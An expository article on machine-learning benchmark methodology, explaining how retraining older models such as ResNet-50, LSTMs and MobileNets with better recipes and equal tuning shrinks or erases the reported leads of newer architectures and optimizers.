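# Retrained older models versus newer architectures on machine-learning benchmarks

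## How machine-learning papers compare a new model with an old one

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Researchers usually argue for a new kind of model by showing that it scores higher than older kinds on a shared test. In several areas, other researchers later retrained an older model with a better procedure and matched or beat the newer designs that had outscored it. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning and found weak comparisons with older methods in many fields, including recommender systems, document search, graph learning and reinforcement learning. What a retrained older model's score shows about the newer designs depends on how the original papers compared the two.

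### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a data set with a scoring rule that researchers treat as a sign of progress on a more general task, such as sorting photographs by what they show or translating Japanese into English. The best-known benchmark for image classification is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. Its usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model's first guess is the correct label. Machine-translation researchers have mostly used BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference translation.

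Researchers first split the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing between settings, and a test set for the final score. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt summarizes the rules in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." A test score is a reliable estimate only if nobody has used the test set to make choices, which is hard to ensure with public benchmarks because anyone can download them and try again. (Papers report ImageNet scores on its official validation set, which serves as a test set.) The damage seems smaller than one might fear, since the studies that Liao and colleagues collected found little or no overfitting to the test data on ImageNet and other popular benchmarks, even after a decade of reuse.

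A leaderboard is a list of models ranked by score on a fixed benchmark. It can be a website or a results table in a paper. For a recent website, described in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to collect 27,723 results on 111 data sets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. The top entry is called the "state of the art", a status authors like to claim. According to Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, often more than 30% of papers at the major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 used that phrase in their abstracts.

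### Architectures and training recipes

A model's architecture consists of the operations it applies to its input, their order and their size. Five families of architecture come up repeatedly in disputes over old and new designs.

- Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image and apply the same weights at every position. ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network from 2015, is the usual reference model.
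- Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control what the summary keeps.
- Transformers, which date from 2017, drop the running summary in favor of attention, a mechanism that lets the computation for one word draw on information from other positions in the text. Most large language models are transformers.
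- State-space models bring back a running summary of fixed size, with an update rule simple enough to compute in parallel during training. In Mamba, a design from 2023, the update depends on the current input.
- Graph networks work on items joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. In the message-passing kind, each item updates its own description from those of its neighbors. Graph transformers use attention, and neither kind has won: in October 2026 message-passing networks led on 47.2% of the data sets that Ritzert compared, and graph transformers on 39.1%.

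A training recipe is everything about how a model is trained other than its architecture, and it has many parts. Most of the examples below come from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021), which compares recipes for ResNet-50.

| Part of the recipe | What it determines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The measure of error that training reduces | Cross-entropy, binary cross-entropy |
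| Optimizer | The rule that turns errors into changes to the weights | Gradient descent with momentum, AdamW, LAMB |
| Learning rate and schedule | The size of those changes, and how it shrinks over time | A tenfold cut every 30 epochs, or a smooth cosine curve |
| Length | The number of epochs, or passes through the training set | 90 to 600 |
| Batch size | The number of examples behind each change | 256 to 2,048 |
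| Data augmentation | Random alterations to the training examples | Crops, mirror images, blends of two photographs |
| Regularization | Curbs on memorizing the training set | Weight decay, randomly skipped layers |

Researchers who compare models on ImageNet normally train them all on the same photographs. Developers of language models choose their own text, so their models can differ in training data as well as in training recipe.

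Most entries in the table involve hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, unlike the weights, which are learned during training. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. A "scientific" hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. A "nuisance" hyperparameter must be tuned separately for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. A "fixed" hyperparameter stays constant, so the conclusion may hold only for that value. In the guide's example, someone wants to know whether more layers lower a network's error. The best learning rate generally depends on the architecture, so using the same one for every depth would favor the depths it suits. Comparing a convolutional network with a transformer is the same kind of experiment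 with a much larger change, so nearly every training setting becomes a nuisance hyperparameter.

### How authors fill in a results table

Suppose a group has designed a new image classifier. They train it with various settings, keep the version that does best on the validation set, and put its test score in the bottom row of a table. The rows above hold the baselines, the existing models that the new one has to beat. For each baseline, the group can train the model themselves, download its developers' released weights and rerun only the test, or copy a score from an earlier paper.

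Researchers can retrain the old model, rerun the test on the existing version, or copy its published score. Retraining takes the most compute, but it lets them give both models the same data, training recipe and amount of tuning. Rerunning the test evaluates both models with the same procedure, but the old model keeps its original training recipe, which may be years old. If they copy the score, the evaluation procedure may differ as well.

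Copying is common. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that authors rarely copied comparison scores before 2015. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers did. The habit has carried over to large language models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download: 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and 8 reran the other models under one evaluation setup. (Language models did the coding. A script checked their quotations, but no human has yet checked their readings.)

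Copying a baseline's published results saves the time and money needed to reproduce them, and it is the only option for models that nobody outside the company can run. The baseline's developers also had good reason to train it well, so their results may represent it more fairly than a rival's hurried rerun. Copying is a bigger problem when a paper does not disclose it, because readers then cannot tell whether the models ran under the same conditions. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a technique for data sets in which one class is rare, describes a paper whose results exactly match an earlier paper's on all nine data sets they share, with no statement that the baselines were copied.

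Many papers add a second table for an ablation, in which the researchers remove or replace one component, leave everything else unchanged, retrain the model and see how far the score falls. Google's machine-learning glossary gives the example of a classifier with ten input features and 88% precision. If the developer retrains it without one feature and precision drops to 55%, that feature was probably important; if precision stays at 88%, the feature probably mattered little.

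### Architecture, training and noise

Wightman and colleagues wrote down what a benchmark score depends on:

accuracy = *f*(A, T, N)

Here A is the architecture, T is the training setting with its hyperparameters, and N is measurement noise. N includes random variation between runs, such as that caused by different starting weights. Wightman and colleagues also include the overfitting that comes from trying many configurations and reporting the best.

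Call the old architecture and its recipe A₁ and T₁, and the new ones A₂ and T₂. Leaving noise aside, the gap in a results table splits into two parts:

*f*(A₂, T₂) − *f*(A₁, T₁) = [*f*(A₂, T₂) − *f*(A₁, T₂)] + [*f*(A₁, T₂) − *f*(A₁, T₁)]

When a paper copies the old model's score from an earlier publication and trains the new model with a newer recipe, the difference between the scores combines two effects. One is the effect of the new recipe on the old architecture, and the other is the effect of changing the architecture while keeping the new recipe. Readers can't separate them unless someone retrains the old model with the new recipe. Suppose the old model scored 76 and the new one scores 80. If the old model reaches 79 when retrained, three of the four points came from the recipe and one from the architecture.

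The architecture's share of the improvement also depends on which training recipe both models use. With the old recipe, that share might be half a point or three points, because some designs respond to a recipe much more than others do. Wightman and colleagues note that the best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so a shared recipe can favor one side. Ideally, one would train each architecture A with its own best recipe, which they write T*(A), and then compare the results, but they add that this is unrealistic because researchers have limited time and resources.

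### From a higher score to a better architecture

When a paper introduces an architecture and reports a higher score than an older model's, readers tend to credit the architecture for the improvement.

1. The new model scored higher than the old one on the benchmark.
2. The old model's score is the best that it can reach.
3. The two training runs differ only in architecture.
4. The gap is larger than chance would produce.
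5. Therefore the new architecture is better.

A reader can check premise 1 by looking at the table, though an average over many tasks can hide how small or uneven a lead is. Oh compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of three fairly lenient checks: that its lead was not tiny compared with the variation between tasks, that it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and that it would stay ahead whichever fifth of the tasks was removed.

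Papers usually leave premise 2 unstated, and it is a strong claim. Before Wightman and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and reached 80.4%, published ImageNet scores for the architecture already ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, so a new model's lead depended on which score it was compared with. The problem is current in graph learning, where Ritzert found that 67.1% of the papers he analyzed include at least one result significantly below a score that another paper had already reported for the same method. Some of those gaps, though probably not most, may exist because papers used different evaluation rules for the same data set, which his extraction cannot always distinguish.

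Türkoğlu counted 73 claims of a new architectural or training idea in the 40 reports he examined. Only 19 came with a controlled test that compared models with and without the idea, at the same size and on the same data. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 had no comparison. He notes that an untested claim may still be true.

Premises 2 and 3 also conflict. If each architecture has its own best recipe, researchers often can't train two models with the same recipe and get the best performance from both. To be workable, premise 3 has to allow different recipes, provided that the researchers put equal effort into finding them.

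To check premise 4, researchers can repeat a run with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and see how much the score changes. Few do this for large models, because each repetition uses another full training budget. Four of Türkoğlu's 40 reports state more than one training run, and none of the 26 from 2024 onward does. In machine translation, Marie and colleagues found that use of statistical significance tests fell sharply after 2016.

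The usual conclusion that the new model is "better" also leaves out "on this benchmark". Hardt reports that the order of models on ImageNet carries over well to other data sets, even to one that researchers built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, although the scores do not. This addresses the concern about the choice of data, but it doesn't show that the order comes from the architectures, because a model can benefit from a good training recipe on every data set.

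Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, point out that once a class of models gains recognition for high scores, more people work on it, tune it and find better configurations, which raises its scores further. They ask how well another class would have done with the same time, computation and talent.

### From a tie to no improvement

When someone retrains an old model and it catches up, it is tempting to run the argument backwards:

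1. With a better recipe, the old model equals or beats the new model's published score.
2. The retrained model still has the old architecture.
3. The new model would gain nothing from a better recipe of its own.
4. The experiment was precise enough to detect a real difference.
5. The tie would persist with larger models, more data and more computation.
6. Therefore the new architecture added nothing.

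An ablation removes one part of a model and keeps everything else the same, so an unchanged score means that the removed part hardly mattered. This comparison resembles an ablation, but it changes the training recipe as well as the architecture. If T₃ is the better recipe, the retrained old model scores *f*(A₁, T₃), while the published score of its rival is still *f*(A₂, T₂). The comparison lacks *f*(A₂, T₃), the new architecture's score with the better recipe. Premise 3 replaces that score with an assumption, the same one that premise 2 of the usual inference makes about the other model.

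Even if premises 3 to 5 are false, a tie means that the published gap can no longer support the claim that the new architecture is better. The claim could still be true, and showing that it is false takes more runs. Researchers have since tested both inferences by retraining old models with new recipes and new models with the same recipes, tuning both sides equally, repeating runs with other seeds and increasing the scale.

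## How much training alone improves an old image classifier

The simplest of these experiments changes only an old network's training recipe. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with ResNet-50. Better training has raised its ImageNet accuracy from about 76% to just over 80%, a larger gain over the original than was reported for any of three well-known modified ResNets.

### Six recipes for one network

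Wightman and colleagues collected the training recipes that earlier researchers had used on the unmodified network and added three of their own, A1, A2 and A3. The earlier recipes include FixRes, from a 2019 paper on image resolution, DeiT, from a 2021 paper on transformers for images, and FAMS, from a 2021 paper on enlarging networks.

| Recipe | Epochs | Optimizer | Learning-rate schedule | Top-1 accuracy |
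|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet paper | 90 | Gradient descent with momentum | Tenfold cut every 30 epochs | 75.3% |
| PyTorch library | 90 | Gradient descent with momentum | Tenfold cut every 30 epochs | 76.1% |
| FixRes | 120 | Gradient descent with momentum | Tenfold cut every 30 epochs | 77.0% |
| DeiT | 300 | AdamW | Cosine | 78.4% |
| FAMS | 400 | Gradient descent with momentum | Small cut every epoch | 79.5% |
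| A1 | 600 | LAMB | Cosine | 80.4% |

The first gain, from 75.3% to 76.1%, may not come entirely from training. PyTorch's version of ResNet-50, which Wightman and colleagues used, shrinks the image at a slightly different point inside some of its blocks than the original does. That difference does not explain the remaining 4.3 points. A1 also crops the test photographs less tightly than the older recipes, but this changed the average score over ten seeds by less than 0.1 points.

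### What changed in the recipe

The old recipe trained the network on each photograph 90 times, varying the images mainly with random crops and mirroring. A1, which uses a cosine learning-rate schedule, trains it on each photograph 600 times. With that much repetition, a network can start to memorize the 1.28 million photographs, so much of the rest of the A1 recipe makes memorizing harder.

Mixup blends two training photographs, *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, and their labels, *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ, in the same proportion:

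*x̃* = λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*x*ⱼ

*ỹ* = λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*y*ⱼ

Mixup blends two photographs in a proportion λ, a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution whose shape depends on a hyperparameter α. A1 sets α to 0.2 for Mixup, so one photograph dominates most blends. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into the other, and λ is the share of the final image that one of them covers. A1 sets α to 1 for CutMix, which makes every proportion equally likely. Each batch gets either Mixup or CutMix, at random.

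Three more techniques add randomness to training. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotations and color shifts. Repeated augmentation puts several differently altered copies of the same photograph into one batch. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen blocks of the network during training, so that no block can depend too heavily on another.

Wightman and colleagues also changed the loss. Suppose Mixup produces an image that is 70% dog and 30% cat. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the network should answer "dog" with probability 0.7 and "cat" with probability 0.3. Binary cross-entropy instead poses a separate yes-or-no question for each category *k*:

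*L* = −Σₖ [*t*ₖ log *p*ₖ + (1 − *t*ₖ) log(1 − *p*ₖ)]

Here *p*ₖ is the network's probability that category *k* is present, and *t*ₖ is the correct answer. Wightman and colleagues set *t* to 1 for both the dog and the cat, reasoning that a person could probably recognize both. Among the settings they tried for A2, the best score was 79.85% with binary cross-entropy and 79.31% with ordinary cross-entropy.

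They had trouble getting gradient descent with momentum to work with this loss, and chose LAMB, an optimizer for large batches that scales each layer's step to the size of its weights.

The effect of a training technique depends on the rest of the procedure. Stochastic depth raised A1's accuracy from 79.94% to 80.38%, but the same amount of it lowered the accuracy of A3, which trains for only 100 epochs, from 78.06% to 77.57%. The learning rate mattered more than most named techniques such as stochastic depth. Raising it from 0.002 to 0.005 increased A2's accuracy from 78.24% to 79.85%.

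PyTorch's image-library developers reached 80.86% with a different recipe, described in *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021). They trained for 600 epochs with the old optimizer and ordinary cross-entropy, so neither LAMB nor the new loss is essential. Starting from 76.13%, they added one change at a time. Longer training added 1.8 points, tuning the weight decay added 0.5, and no other step added more than 0.4. They warn that the 1.8-point figure is misleading, because extra epochs on top of the old recipe would have gained much less. Resizing the test photographs, which isn't training, added another 0.2 points. Most of the scores are the best of three runs.

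### How much of the gain computation buys

Wightman and colleagues designed their three procedures for different budgets, and timed each on four V100 GPUs, a data-center chip from 2017.

| Procedure | Epochs | Training image size | Hours | GPU-hours | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 600 | 224 × 224 | 110 | 440 | 80.4% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 × 224 | 55 | 220 | 79.8% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 × 160 | 15 | 60 | 78.1% |

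Part of the improvement comes from more computation, with diminishing returns. Going from A3 to A2 takes 160 more GPU-hours and adds 1.7 points. Going from A2 to A1 takes another 220 GPU-hours and adds 0.6 points.

A3, however, takes less computation than the old PyTorch recipe. Its training images have about half as many pixels as full-sized ones, and a convolutional network's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. A3's 100 epochs therefore take about as much computation as 51 epochs at full size, compared with 90 in the old recipe. A3 still scores 2 points higher, so nearly half of the 4.3-point gain needs no extra computation per training run, although finding the new recipe took many runs.

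### The shrinking leads of ResNet's variants

By 2021 ResNet-50 had several popular variants of about the same size. SE-ResNet-50 adds "squeeze-and-excitation" blocks, which average each channel of the network over the whole image and use the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. ResNeXt-50 splits its filters into parallel groups. ResNet-50-D changes the first layers and how the network shrinks the image. Each had a higher published score than ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues used their own training procedures on all three, and the table shows each variant's lead over ResNet-50 in percentage points.

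| Variant | Lead in original scores | Lead under A1 | Lead under A2 | Lead under A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

ResNet-50-D, a variant of ResNet-50, had a published score of 79.3%, against 76.1% for the original. Under A1, the variant scores 80.7% and the original 80.4%. The new recipe added 4.3 points to ResNet-50 but only 1.4 to the variant, probably because the variant already had some of the same benefits. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) points out that the variant's designers had changed the training as well as the architecture, by adding Mixup and label smoothing, which softens the correct labels to keep the network from becoming overconfident.

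The leads under A1 probably understate what the variants can do. Wightman and colleagues tuned A1 for ResNet-50 and applied it to the other networks without adjustment. Networks less like ResNet-50 sometimes scored below their published results. The transformer ViT-B fell from 81.8% to 80.4%, and the convolutional network EfficientNet-B4 from 82.9% to 81.6%. When the same researchers tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for a small transformer, each network scored higher than the other under its own recipe. The A1 scores also come from single runs, and repeated runs of ResNet-50 differ by about 0.1 points, so a lead of 0.1 is not evidence that one network is better.

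ResNeXt-50's lead over ResNet-50 looks real but small. It holds under all three procedures, and with PyTorch's recipe, which was also developed on ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 scores 81.2% against ResNet-50's 80.9%. Squeeze-and-excitation trails ResNet-50 under A1 but leads it under A2, so the case against it is weaker than the A1 column suggests.

Stored scores can mislead in the same way when researchers test a new training method. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compares accuracies stored in a public collection of models with those of freshly trained copies on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs. Retraining the old model reduced a gain measured against its stored score to about a fifth of its original size.

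### Training, architecture and scaling in larger ResNets

Bello and colleagues measured the effects of training and architecture separately on ResNet-200, which is four times as deep as ResNet-50. Changes to the training recipe raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two design changes, squeeze-and-excitation and ResNet-D, then raised it to 83.4%. The training changes account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained, or about three-quarters. They found a similar split in video classification, where training added 4.0 points to a ResNet and the two design changes added 0.8.

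How much each change contributed is less certain, because it depends on the order in which the changes were added. Extending training from 90 to 350 epochs lowered the score by 0.5 points at first, because the network overfitted, and helped only after regularization was added. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network's final layer, also lowered the score at first. Reducing the weight decay then raised the score by 1.5 points, the largest single gain, partly because the combined regularization had been too strong.

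The two design changes added 1.2 points on top of a strong recipe, noticeably more than similar changes added to ResNet-50 under A1. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks differ in depth and training recipe, but they do show that these designs can still help when training is good. Training alone can also reach more than 82.2%. With slightly stronger regularization than A2, Wightman and colleagues got 82.7% from the shallower ResNet-152 at the same image size.

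Bello and colleagues also studied whether to spend extra computation on a deeper network, a wider one or larger images. Widening the network worked best in 10-epoch runs, but wide networks overfitted in 350-epoch runs, where deepening worked best. Larger images brought diminishing returns. Scaling rules that researchers had derived from short runs or small models therefore worked poorly for long runs.

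The resulting family, ResNet-RS, competed with EfficientNet, a 2019 family whose basic design came from an automated search. Bello and colleagues trained their ResNets much as EfficientNet's designers had trained theirs, which makes the comparison fairer than most. With both models at 84.0% accuracy, a training step on Google's TPU chips took 1.1 seconds for the ResNet and 3.0 seconds for the EfficientNet, even though the ResNet had 3.8 times as many weights and did 1.8 times as much arithmetic. The EfficientNet was slower because it moved more data in and out of memory for each calculation. EfficientNets also became faster when Bello and colleagues gave them smaller images, but the ResNets were still faster.

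### Fine-tuning on other data sets

People often fine-tune an ImageNet network, which means continuing its training on their own photographs. Much of the improvement from A1 then disappears. Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 from the old PyTorch weights and from their own weights, and adapted the settings to each data set.

| Data set | Old PyTorch weights | A1 weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
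| ImageNet, without fine-tuning | 76.1% | 80.4% | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist 2019 (plants and animals) | 73.2% | 73.9% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 86.9% | 0.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.5% | 92.7% | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98.2% | 98.3% | 0.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.0 |

Scores already near 98% leave little room for improvement, but this doesn't explain the small gains on CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist. The iNaturalist test set has only 3,003 photographs, so its scores have a sampling error of about 0.8 points, and even the largest gain in the table could be chance. A2 scored 75.0% on iNaturalist, better than A1, but did slightly worse than the old weights on both CIFAR sets.

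Bello and colleagues got a more favorable result with ResNet-152 and a milder training recipe. Compared with standard training, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 85.5% to 88.1% and the score on a test of outlining objects in photographs from 70.0 to 78.2. Gains from training can therefore carry over to other tasks, but a recipe that adds 4 points on ImageNet may add almost nothing elsewhere. Bello and colleagues expected training improvements to generalize less well than architectural ones, because techniques such as data augmentation suit particular tasks and amounts of data.

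On a new task, earlier training can matter more than a network's architecture. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, compared convolutional networks and transformers on microscope images of cells. Starting from pretrained weights raised the accuracy of a convolutional network by 3.4 points and that of a transformer by 2.7. The best pretrained networks of the two kinds scored 91.35% and 91.27%. Unlike A1's effect, this benefit comes from additional training data as well as the recipe, but it also distorts comparisons if only one of the networks receives it. Graemer and Di Caprio conclude that it largely explains the advantage an earlier study reported for convolutional networks on the same images.

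On chest X-rays, however, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that a modern convolutional network consistently beat a transformer when both were fully fine-tuned.

### Where retrained convolutional networks stand now

ResNet-50 seems to be close to its limit at the usual image size. Hugging Face's *Trick or ResNet Treat* gives results for several small ResNets that Wightman trained in 2024 with a 3,600-epoch recipe. ResNet-34 reached 77.4%, up from 73.3% with the old recipe and 76.4% with A1. ResNet-50-D rose only from 80.7% to 81.0%, though Wightman thought further tuning would help.

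Recent work on optimizers has mostly made ResNet-50 faster to train. In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective*, Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 for one epoch and reached above 52% accuracy with the Muon optimizer, against 30.5% with gradient descent. They found that the network's capacity increasingly limits accuracy in longer runs. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) reports 78.05% after 100 epochs with a new optimizer, up from 77.42%. A3 had reached about the same accuracy in 100 epochs five years earlier, on smaller images.

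At about 81%, the retrained ResNet-50 is still behind the best current designs of similar size. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.2% for a small transformer with recent improvements and lists 82.1% for ConvNeXt-T, a modernized convolutional network. The transformer leads ResNet-50's old PyTorch score by 6.1 points and PyTorch's retrained version by 1.3, so better training removes more than three-quarters of the gap. The remaining 1.3 points are a plausible estimate of what newer designs add at this size, if their training recipes are about as good as the retrained network's.

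Some papers still use the old scores. *PURe* (2025) introduces a new building block for ResNets and compares its 81.2% with figures from the original ResNet paper. The retrained ResNet-50 comes within 0.4 points of that score. But the new network trained for only 90 epochs, and its score after 600 is unknown.

In the MobileNet family of networks for phones, retraining an older and a newer network with similar recipes cut the newer one's lead from 4.6 points to 0.9. MobileNet-V1, from 2017, originally scored 70.9%, and MobileNet-V3 Large, from 2019, scored 75.5%. Hugging Face's *MobileNet Baselines* describes how Wightman raised the older network's score to 75.4% with a 3,600-epoch recipe, nearly matching the newer network's original score. He then trained the newer network with a similar recipe, and Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025) lists its score as 76.3%. The newer network also needs only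 about a third of the arithmetic.

Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, trained small versions of MobileNet-V3 and MobileNet-V4 from scratch on three data sets, with the same settings and 20 epochs for each. The older MobileNet-V3 scored higher on all three, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. MobileNet-V4's designers had trained their small version for 9,600 epochs on ImageNet, so Shahriar's result may reflect the short training more than the design.

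## When the new model is tuned harder than the old one

Wightman and colleagues tuned their recipes for ResNet-50, the older network. Groups that introduce a new model usually put more effort into tuning it than into tuning the old one, so part of the new model's lead may come from the extra tuning.

### The tuning budget

A tuning budget is the number of configurations researchers try, or the computation they use, while looking for a model's best hyperparameters. A larger budget gives them more chances to find good settings and to get a lucky run, so a model's reported score depends partly on the budget.

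Authors can favor their own model without meaning to. While designing it, they train one version after another, and when a version does poorly, they change a setting and try again. By the time the design is final, they have also found settings that suit it. They usually add the baseline late, with settings from its original paper or a software library.

*FON* (2026), which introduces a language model that drafts and then revises its text, acknowledges that its comparison may favor the new model. All the models share one set of hyperparameters, which the developers chose while working on FON, and they leave a separate search for the baselines to future work. They report that the baselines do about as well as in earlier papers, but this is reassuring only if those papers tuned them well, which readers often can't check. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter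 Tuning of Recommendation Models*, found that much of the published research on recommender systems barely documents how the baselines were tuned.

In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) measured this imbalance in tuning for image classifiers trained on very few photographs. They tuned an ordinary classifier and eight specialized methods with the same automatic search, trying 100 or 250 configurations of each method on each data set. For three of the methods, they could compare their results with published results from a similar setup with 50 training images per category.

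| New method | Baseline as published | Baseline retuned | Change in new method's score | New method retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 58.2% | about −0.5 | 54.2% |
| Harmonic networks (CIFAR-10) | 52.2% | 58.2% | about −2 | 56.5% |
| Full convolution (ImageNet) | 26.4% | 45.0% | about +5 | 36.6% |

The baselines gained 6 to 19 points, while the scores of two of the three new methods hardly changed, which suggests that their designers had already tuned them well. All three new methods ended up scoring below the baseline. The comparison is approximate because each group drew its own small sample of training images, and Brigato and colleagues used a slightly harder version of the CIFAR-10 test.

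Across Brigato and colleagues' six data sets, the tuned baseline averaged 67.9%. Only harmonic networks did better, with 68.7%, and the third-best method scored 64.9%. The search may have favored the baseline slightly, even though every method got the same number of trials. Some of the specialized methods have extra hyperparameters, so their trials had to cover more possibilities, and Brigato and colleagues chose the training length based on early experiments with the baseline.

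### Three recurrent networks and one tuner

The best-known case of an undertuned older architecture is the LSTM. By 2017, several newer recurrent networks had outscored it on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English newspaper text on which researchers tested how well a model predicts the next word. The score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *N* is the number of words in the test text, and *p* is the probability the model gave each word *w*ᵢ given the words before it. Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

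In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained the LSTM and two newer designs. One, the Recurrent Highway Network, updates its running summary of the text several times for each word. The other is a recurrent cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates, partly for its performance on the Penn Treebank itself.

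They tuned all three with Google's Vizier, a black-box tuner that chooses new settings based on the validation scores of earlier ones. Vizier set the learning rate, the weight decay, several kinds of dropout and how the weights were divided between the recurrent cell and the table that represents each word. The total number of weights was fixed at 10 million or 24 million, so no design could score better just by being larger.

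| Network | Best earlier test perplexity | Retuned, 10 million weights | Retuned, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Cell found by automated search | 62.4 (54 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first as its perplexity fell by 10.7, compared with 3.2 for the highway network and 2.7 for the searched cell, which now had fewer than half as many weights as before. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved less because its designers had already tuned it more, and they call such tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development". The designers of the searched cell had also run a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter.

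Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored the LSTM, and it did in one respect, because they tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth for each rival. With one layer and 24 million weights, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the searched cell 59.7. This is a tie, since they estimate from repeated runs that only a gap of about 1.0 is reliable. The highway network did worse than the LSTM at all three LSTM depths, although they did not retrain the deeper highway network that had achieved the published 65.4. The results undermine the claim that the newer designs were better than the LSTM, but they are weaker evidence that the LSTM was better than the searched cell.

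Another group, working at the same time, reached 57.3 with a three-layer LSTM of the same size, so the LSTM's good score does not depend on this one experiment.

Earlier researchers had reused settings tuned for the Penn Treebank when training models on Wikitext-2, a text collection about twice as large. Melis and colleagues measured the effect. On Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM with 24 million weights scored 76.3 with its Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 after they tuned it on Wikitext-2. The searched cell scored 69.8 and the highway network 75.6, both tuned on Wikitext-2. With its Penn Treebank settings, the LSTM would therefore have ranked last of the three instead of first.

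Retuning did not help everywhere. On Enwik8, where models predict single characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character (lower is better) with 46 million weights, and the searched cell scored 1.33. None of them matched the highway network's published score of 1.27, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for only 14 epochs, about a tenth as long as the network's designers had.

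The tuner needed about 1,500 training runs for a four-layer LSTM. Melis and colleagues estimated that a grid search with five values for each of six hyperparameters would need 6⁵ runs, or nearly 8,000, but the correct figure is 5⁶, or 15,625. Even that grid would only be expected to come within 3.0 perplexity points of the tuner's best result. The LSTM and the searched cell were only 1.4 points apart, so running the whole grid for both networks could still rank them wrongly.

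Melis and colleagues argue that tuning mattered less when neural networks first replaced older language models, because the improvements were large enough to show up even in careless comparisons. The differences between later designs were much smaller. The 2017 result covers only recurrent networks, so it does not show how they compare with transformers at today's scale.

### Optimizers and an undertuned AdamW

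The same imbalance has affected recent claims about optimizers. An optimizer is part of the training recipe, but researchers introduce new ones much as they introduce architectures, with a table showing that the new method beats an older baseline. The baseline here is AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Most papers on rival optimizers have claimed that the new optimizer trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

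Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which they revised in October 2026, tested AdamW and ten rivals on transformers with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict general text, and measured speed by the amount of text needed:

speedup = *D*(AdamW) / *D*(new optimizer)

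Here *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model must train on to reach a given loss. A speedup of 1.4 means AdamW needs 40% more tokens to reach the same loss.

Many of the earlier papers had trained AdamW with a recipe that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a model with 100 million weights trained up to twice as fast. Tuning one hyperparameter of the old optimizer thus gave as large a speedup as researchers had claimed for most of the new ones.

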